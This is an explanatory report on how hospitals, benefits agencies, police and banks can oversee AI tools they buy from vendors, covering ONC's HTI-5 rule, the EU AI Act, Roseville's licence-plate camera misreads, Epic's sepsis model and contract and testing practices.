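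The letter is more persuasive on legal duties. Under a federal anti-discrimination rule, healthcare providers must make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age. A hospital can't easily do that if the vendor won't disclose a tool's inputs. For this purpose, it may be enough for one compliance officer to read the card once, even if doctors never read it.

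Other groups took positions between the two. The American Hospital Association supported cutting duplicate requirements but asked ONC to keep this one, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The American College of Physicians (ACP, 2026) warned that a lack of clarity could undermine clinicians' trust. In case ONC thought the existing framework needed refinement, the college suggested an alternative that would match oversight to risk and hold developers accountable.

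Neither ONC nor California offered the evidence that would settle the dispute. ONC could have asked developers to report how often people opened the cards, separately for clinicians and for the staff who choose software. An experiment would have been better. Researchers could have asked hospital committees to choose between two tools, one of which had a serious weakness for their patients, and given the cards to a random half of the committees. If the committees with cards had avoided the weaker tool more often, that would have shown that the cards were useful even if doctors never read them.

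### The final rule

ONC released the final version of HTI-5 on 26 October 2026. It had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification requirements but, after objections, removed only 14 and revised seven. The final rule still removes the model card requirements. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), it ends the duties to supply the information in the cards, to let users see and change it, and to manage the risks of predictive tools. These changes take effect on 28 December 2026.

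In the final rule, ONC again relied on the argument that clinicians seldom used the cards. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but considered the safety of algorithms a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the anti-discrimination rule. Many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, so only the anti-discrimination rule would still apply to them.

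Developers may still publish cards, and hospitals can ask for them in their contracts. Hospital and clinician groups objected that the change would leave them to vet AI tools themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule, HTI-6, which it could propose before the end of 2026.

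ONC kept a requirement that comes closer to showing how oversight works in practice than the model cards did. Certified software must still let users give feedback on "evidence-based" tools, which apply established medical knowledge, for instance to warn about a drug allergy. According to HIMSS, the software must be able to export the tool's intervention, the action taken, the user, the date, the location and the user's comments. A hospital could use these records to calculate how often doctors reject a warning. But according to National Law Review, the surviving requirement is for evidence-based tools. It doesn't cover a predictive sepsis alert, whose mistakes are probably harder for a doctor to recognise.

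Data of this kind are available for another federal programme. Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, is running a pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records of the pilot through a lawsuit. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and that the share rose to 84% after clinical staff reviewed them. The reviewers therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not approved (22 of every 38).

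No developer could have put that figure in a card before the pilot began. Like any override rate, it doesn't show whether the reviewers were right, but a card could have helped an auditor choose which decisions to re-examine. The vendors in the pilot earn part of their pay from the savings on refused treatments, so wrong refusals would be the first thing to check. A card that named only the tool's developer and funder would have left out how the vendors are paid.

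## How can an organisation oversee a system it bought?

A deployer answers for the decisions it makes with a purchased system, but the vendor often holds the logs and test data and decides when the software changes. If the benefits agency wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant appeals to the agency. But if the tool runs on the vendor's servers, the agency may not know that the vendor installed a new version the night before. The deployer can make up for some of this by testing the system on its own cases, but it depends on the law and the contract for the rest.

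### What the vendor and the deployer owe each other

The European Commission's *Article 13* text lists what a vendor must put in the instructions for a high-risk system. The instructions must state the accuracy the deployer can expect, the known circumstances that could change it and, "when appropriate", how the system performs for particular groups of people. They must also cover maintenance, including software updates, and any changes the vendor had planned when it first assessed the system against the Act. Where relevant, they must explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

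The benefits agency would learn a lot from good instructions. But Article 13 requires the vendor to give the agency information about its tests, not the test data, and doesn't expressly require notice before each unplanned update.

Under Article 26, the agency must follow the instructions, monitor the tool, and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the vendor first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. A public authority may not use a high-risk system that should be in the EU's database but isn't.

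These monitoring duties assume that the agency can see what the tool is doing, but the vendor may hold the evidence. Suppose the vendor's server starts dropping the second page of scanned payslips. The vendor's error log would show thousands of incomplete files, while the agency would see only a few more refusals than usual.

### When a buyer becomes the provider

A deployer can also take on the vendor's legal duties, sometimes without meaning to. Under the European Commission's *Article 25* text, this happens in three situations, which the benefits agency could get into as follows:

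- It puts its own name or trademark on the high-risk tool. A contract can still assign the duties differently.
- It makes a "substantial modification" to the tool, which remains high-risk.
- It takes a system that wasn't high-risk, such as a general chatbot it bought for drafting letters, and uses it to recommend who should get a benefit.

The second, substantial modification, is the hardest to predict. Retraining the tool on the agency's own claims might count, while changing the colour of the "reject" button surely doesn't. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on this point and on how vendors and buyers share responsibility. Until the guidelines appear, an agency that plans to retrain a tool should get the vendor's written view on who will be the provider afterwards.

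When a buyer becomes the provider, the original vendor has to cooperate. Since the July 2026 amendments, this expressly includes, where relevant, supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. But a vendor that has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one has no such duty. An agency that used such a vendor's chatbot to screen claims would have all of a provider's duties but no right under Article 25 to the documents it needed to meet them.

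Article 25 gives test access to a buyer that becomes a provider but, oddly, not to one that remains a deployer. An agency that uses the tool as sold therefore has to negotiate for that access.

### Seven in ten alerts were wrong in Roseville

Flock Safety sells cameras that read the licence plates of passing cars and compare them with a "hotlist" of plates linked to stolen vehicles and serious crimes. *Business Insider* obtained records on the cameras' accuracy from the police department in Roseville, California, which gives the totals on its website. Of 1,427 alerts about stolen or felony vehicles, 1,011 (71%) were misreads and 416 (29%) were correct matches. The alerts date from 2023 and 2024, according to Davis Vanguard's *Roseville Police Find Flock Cameras Misread 71% of License Plate Alerts* (2026).

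The denominator is the number of alerts, which is far smaller than the number of plates the cameras read. Flock says its cameras accurately capture 93 of every 100 plates, according to the Institute for Justice (2026), an American legal advocacy group. Suppose cameras with that accuracy read a million plates, including 100 that are on the hotlist. They would correctly flag about 93 of those, but they would also misread 70,000 plates. If one misreading in 300 happened to match a plate on the hotlist, the police would get about 233 false alerts, and 71% of all alerts would be wrong.

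All these inputs except the 93% are invented, but they show that a camera can read most plates correctly and still produce mostly false alerts. Wanted cars are rare, so even a small share of misreadings can outnumber them. A buyer who asks only about the cameras' accuracy will not find out how many alerts its staff will have to reject.

Flock replied that Roseville's set-up was unusual. The city had the cameras photograph only the rear of each car, to avoid recording drivers' faces. Flock also said that the hardware was older and that the cameras were higher and farther from traffic than it recommends. It said its cameras read more than 96% of characters correctly in optimal conditions.

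That figure measures accuracy per character, not per plate. A standard California plate has seven characters, so if the cameras got exactly 96% of characters right and the mistakes were unrelated, they would read only about 75% of plates correctly (0.96⁷). Forrester's *Rules Of The Road*, a research firm's advice to buyers, contrasts "96% accuracy" with "71% inaccuracy", although the two figures measure different things. Roseville could not have used either one to predict how well its own cameras would perform.

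Flock's explanation may well be right. If so, that is a good reason to test each installation, because the company's figures were for cameras that Roseville didn't have.

### Did the police checks work?

Roseville's policy didn't allow officers to stop a car based on an alert alone. A dispatcher had to compare the photograph with the hotlist plate and ask the agency that listed the car whether it was still wanted. An officer then had to find the car, confirm the plate by eye and read it back to the dispatcher. The department reports that no misread led to a stop or arrest.

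This is unusually good evidence for human review because it concerns outcomes. But it is the department's own count, and Davis Vanguard reports the weaker statement that the department was "not aware" of any wrongful stops or arrests. The count also doesn't show that staff recognised all 1,011 misreads, since some alerts may not have led to a stop because officers couldn't find the car. To calculate how often dispatchers caught misreads, the department would need to record the step at which each alert ended.

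Forrester argues that Roseville failed to enforce its verification rule, citing a dispatch supervisor's remark that staff had memorised one recurring bad match. In that case or a similar one, the system kept reading a "9" on a man's plate as an "8" and flagged the car at least six times. The alerts continued after the owner removed a plate cover that officials thought might be responsible.

The remark shows staff working around a fault that nobody had fixed. It doesn't show that anyone skipped a check, and it fits poorly with a record of no wrongful stops. The workaround is still dangerous because, if the car that was really wanted drove past, the alert would display the same number, and a dispatcher who had learned to dismiss that number might not look at the photograph.

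The high error rate may even have helped the dispatchers, who received about two alerts a day, most of them wrong. People tend to miss rare errors, so if Flock's improvements cut Roseville's misreads to one in 20, the department couldn't assume that its earlier record would continue.

Checks elsewhere have failed. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reports that an audit found Los Angeles police had improperly "investigated" 161 people in two months after licence plate readers flagged their cars. The force let its Flock contract expire. Interia's *Policyjne kamery myliły tablice w 7 na 10 alertów. Protesty w USA*, a Polish news report on the Roseville records, says that mistakes in other parts of the US led police to stop innocent drivers at gunpoint and jail some, and that in one case a police dog attacked someone.

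### What ten days of monitoring could have shown

Roseville could have discovered the problem from about ten days of data rather than two years. At two alerts a day, the department would have had 20 alerts by then, and at the later average misread rate, 14 of them would have been misreads. If it had been willing to accept a misread rate of 30%, it would have expected only six. At that rate, 14 or more misreads would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

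The records suggest that the police knew something was wrong. They complained to Flock about blurred images, late alerts and misread characters, and Interia reports that in one week of April 2025, 16 of 17 flagged plates were misreads. But they seem to have lacked a threshold at which somebody had to act, for instance by turning off alerts from any camera if more than half of its last 20 alerts were wrong.

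A count of alerts doesn't include wanted cars that pass without triggering one. Interia reports that this happened too. The police could measure such misses by adding a patrol car's plate to a test list and driving the car past each camera ten times, in daylight and after dark.

Flock proposed repositioning the cameras and changing the software, and says performance has improved considerably. According to Interia, the police had not confirmed this and had not yet analysed their complete data for 2025 and 2026. Without the same count before and after the changes, neither side can show that they worked.

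### Epic's sepsis model and the hospitals that bought it

Hospitals had a similar experience with a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the condition than to a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In an outside test published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre.

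At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Alerts would have been most useful for patients with sepsis whose doctors hadn't given antibiotics promptly, but the model identified only 183 of them.

Epic objected that the test didn't reflect the tuning a hospital has to do before using the model. Different definitions of sepsis may also explain part of the gap. But hundreds of hospitals already had the model, and a buyer who relied on the published AUC would have expected much better performance than Michigan got.

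The result applies to an earlier version of Epic's model. In 2022 the company revised the model and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before use, the health news site STAT reported. Local training probably helps, but it also makes another hospital's test less informative, because two hospitals that train the model separately no longer have quite the same model.

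Many hospitals don't evaluate the predictive models they use on their own data. In a 2025 *Health Affairs* paper, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of American hospitals. About 65% used AI or other predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias. Hospitals that had more money or built their own models were more likely to have done these evaluations. The answers are self-reported, and "evaluated" could mean anything from a careful study to a quick check, so the share with good local evidence is probably lower.

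Once the federal model card requirements end, hospitals will depend more on their contracts for information about what they buy.

### Testing before the contract is signed

The benefits agency has the most bargaining power before it buys. It could take 1,000 old claims that the vendor has never seen, have experienced staff decide them again, and run them through the tool. If the tool got 20 wrong, the error rate would be 2%, with a 95% interval from about 1.3% to 3.1%. The second agency, in the farming area, would expect 40 errors and an interval from about 3.0% to 5.4%, which would be enough to show that the vendor's advertised 2% didn't apply there.

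The vendor shouldn't have the claims in advance, since it could adjust the tool to them. The sample should also include enough difficult cases. A random 1,000 claims at the first agency would contain about 100 from self-employed people, with roughly 11 errors among them, which is too few to say much about that group. The agency could add 300 such claims and report their results separately.

Testing on old claims can miss problems. Old claims may already be neatly scanned, for instance, while new ones arrive as crooked phone photographs. So the agency should next run the tool silently on live claims for a month, recording its recommendations while caseworkers decide without seeing them. This delays the tool's use by a month, but it tests the tool on the agency's real equipment and files. In Roseville, a silent month would have produced about 60 alerts, probably including more than 40 misreads,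 before dispatchers had to act on any.

### What to put in the contract

The table matches the agency's tasks with what the vendor may control and a contract term that would help.

| The agency needs to | The vendor may control | Possible contract term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor errors | The logs | A full copy every night, in a format the agency can search |
| Know which version handled each claim | The timing of updates | 30 days' notice, with a description of every change |
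| Retest the tool | Access to old and new versions | Permission to run test claims through both |
| Learn of faults early | Reports from other customers | A warning within days of any confirmed fault |
| Stop using the tool | The claims data and the software that assigns files | Export of data and logs, and no penalty for a suspension on safety grounds |

A right to "reasonable access to records" does not guarantee that an agency will get them in time. If a cleaner appeals a refusal and the vendor takes ten weeks to find the log entry, the agency may have to decide the appeal without it. Having its own copy of the logs, updated nightly, avoids this delay and also protects the agency if the vendor goes bankrupt or the two are in dispute.

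Incident reporting needs a lower threshold than the law sets. One wrongly refused claim may not be a "serious incident" under the AI Act, but 15 refusals caused by the same misread form are worth reporting whether or not they meet that definition. Forrester recommends that the contract define a reportable error and set a level that triggers review by both sides. It also advises checking whether staff report problems or quietly work around them. The Roseville case, in which dispatchers memorised a plate, supports that advice.

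If the vendor built the tool on another company's model, Article 25 of the AI Act requires a written agreement between the two companies on the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements, which Schnurr, in *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act*, thinks could help make good practice common. The terms would be written for contracts between vendors and their suppliers, but the agency could copy useful clauses into its own contract with the vendor.

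### The same error rate after an update

Suppose the vendor replaces version 2.3 with version 2.4 and reports, truthfully, that the error rate is still 2%. The agency runs its 1,000 test claims through both versions, and each gets 20 wrong. Only eight of the mistakes are the same, so the new version has corrected 12 old errors and introduced 12 new ones.

An average would show no change, but the caseworkers' job has changed a good deal. They had learned that the tool miscounts payslips when someone has two jobs. If it now overlooks housing costs instead, they may keep looking for the old mistake and miss the new one. The agency should read the 12 new errors, update the training, and plant some of the errors among real files to see whether caseworkers notice them.

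Repeating this comparison takes little work because staff already know the right answers. But the test set becomes less reliable over time, because benefit rules change and a vendor that receives the list of failed claims after every update can correct those claims without improving the tool on others. Replacing 200 of the 1,000 claims each year and never giving the vendor the full set would limit both problems.

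Some systems change too often for a full retest each time. For these, the agency could run the 1,000 claims automatically every night and have a person look only when the recommendations change. Someone would read the files if three recommendations changed, but if 90 did, the agency would return to the old version until it knew why, provided the contract allowed it.

### Can the agency afford to stop?

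A right to suspend the tool is of little use if the agency can't manage without it. Its ten caseworkers spend 1,500 hours a month on review. Suppose deciding a claim from scratch takes 20 minutes:

10,000 claims × 20 minutes ÷ 60 = about 3,333 hours

The agency would be more than 1,800 hours short in the first month, and managers who know this will be reluctant to suspend the tool even when they should. Their formal power to stop it is therefore close to what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

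Returning to the previous version is the easiest fallback, since the caseworkers already know its faults. If that version is also defective, the agency could continue existing payments automatically, have caseworkers decide new claims in order of need, and borrow staff from other offices. Rehearsing these fallbacks for a day or two each year might reveal, for instance, that new caseworkers have never decided a claim without the tool.

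### What financial supervisors expect

Banks have bought statistical models for decades, so their supervisors have had to think about vendors for longer than most regulators. The most demanding recent text is *Guideline E-23* from OSFI, Canada's supervisor of banks and insurers. It takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers both models bought from vendors and models built in-house, with stricter requirements for riskier models.

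An institution should list every model that carries more than negligible risk, with its version, origin, approved uses, limitations and next review date. Any modification should prompt a review by people independent of the developers. Monitoring should include thresholds that define a breach and a plan for what happens if the model deteriorates or becomes unavailable. OSFI's reasons for retiring a model include repeated breaches and "excessive overrides". OSFI also expects an institution to keep a retired model for a time as a benchmark or fallback.

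During the consultation, institutions asked OSFI for a grace period to validate vendors' updates after putting them into use, since they often can't control when an update arrives. OSFI refused in a letter published with the guideline. But an institution may set its own exceptions policy that allows it to use a model for limited and specific purposes before validation is complete. OSFI also made no allowance for vendors that won't share documentation, and left each institution to obtain what it needs.

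This is strict, and some institutions may find it unworkable. *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23* (2025), by the law firm Torys, notes that many AI vendors may not yet have the governance, validation and reporting that the guideline calls for. A bank whose vendor installs updates automatically would have to negotiate control over their timing, rely on a narrow exception or find another vendor. But a grace period would have let banks use a version they had not tested to make decisions about customers, which is the risk the guideline is meant to reduce.

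American supervisors have similar expectations but demand much less. On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced their earlier guidance, as the OCC announced in its *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the same principles apply even if a bank doesn't receive a vendor's code, data or methodology. Sound practice is to understand the vendor's model, have someone inside or outside the bank validate it, and keep comparing its outputs with actual outcomes.

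Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for ignoring this guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI, the systems that banks are now least likely to understand from the outside. The agencies planned to request information about these systems but had not done so by July 2026, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

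Like the AI Act, neither text sets a minimum for how often staff must catch a model's mistakes.

### Should small buyers share their tests?

A national benefits agency may be able to insist on nightly logs and 30 days' notice. A local office that handles 500 claims a month probably can't, because the vendor would rather lose the sale than write special terms. The office also lacks the staff to test the system. Deciding 1,000 old claims again at 20 minutes each would take one person about 333 hours, or roughly two months.

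Rules that apply to all buyers can help small ones bargain with vendors. If all Canadian banks need the same documents from a vendor, a small bank benefits because the vendor has to prepare them for the others anyway. Article 13 should have a similar effect in Europe. OSFI also scales its expectations to an institution's size and risk. This reduces the work for a small bank but doesn't give it more leverage, and a wrong refusal harms a claimant just as much when a small office makes it.

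Sharing a test set would reduce each office's workload. If 30 offices each contributed 33 or 34 claims, they could build a set of 1,000 with only about 11 hours of work per office. They could hire one person to run the tests before purchase and after every update, and could jointly refuse to buy from a vendor that wouldn't allow testing.

The pooled result would be a good measure of the tool overall, but not of how it performs at each office. With 33 claims and a 2% error rate, an office would expect to find fewer than one error. Among 30 such offices, there is a better than even chance that at least one would find three or more by luck, which might look alarming. The offices should therefore publish the error rate for each type of claim. An office with many self-employed claimants could then work out its own expected rate, as the agency in the farming area did.

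Sharing also has risks. If all 30 offices rely on one test set with no seasonal workers in it, they will all miss the same fault. A testing body that depends on vendors' fees would have the same conflict of interest as an auditor paid by its client. The vendor may also set the tool up differently in each office, as Flock's cameras in Roseville differed from its standard installation. Every office should therefore still run a few dozen of its own files through the tool after installation to check that it behaves as it did in the shared test.

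Each office has to test its own reviewers, because a caseworker in one office may have time to open the payslips while a caseworker in another doesn't. The offices could share a set of errors to plant, so that each doesn't have to invent its own, but each would still have to plant them in its own queue and count how many its staff caught.
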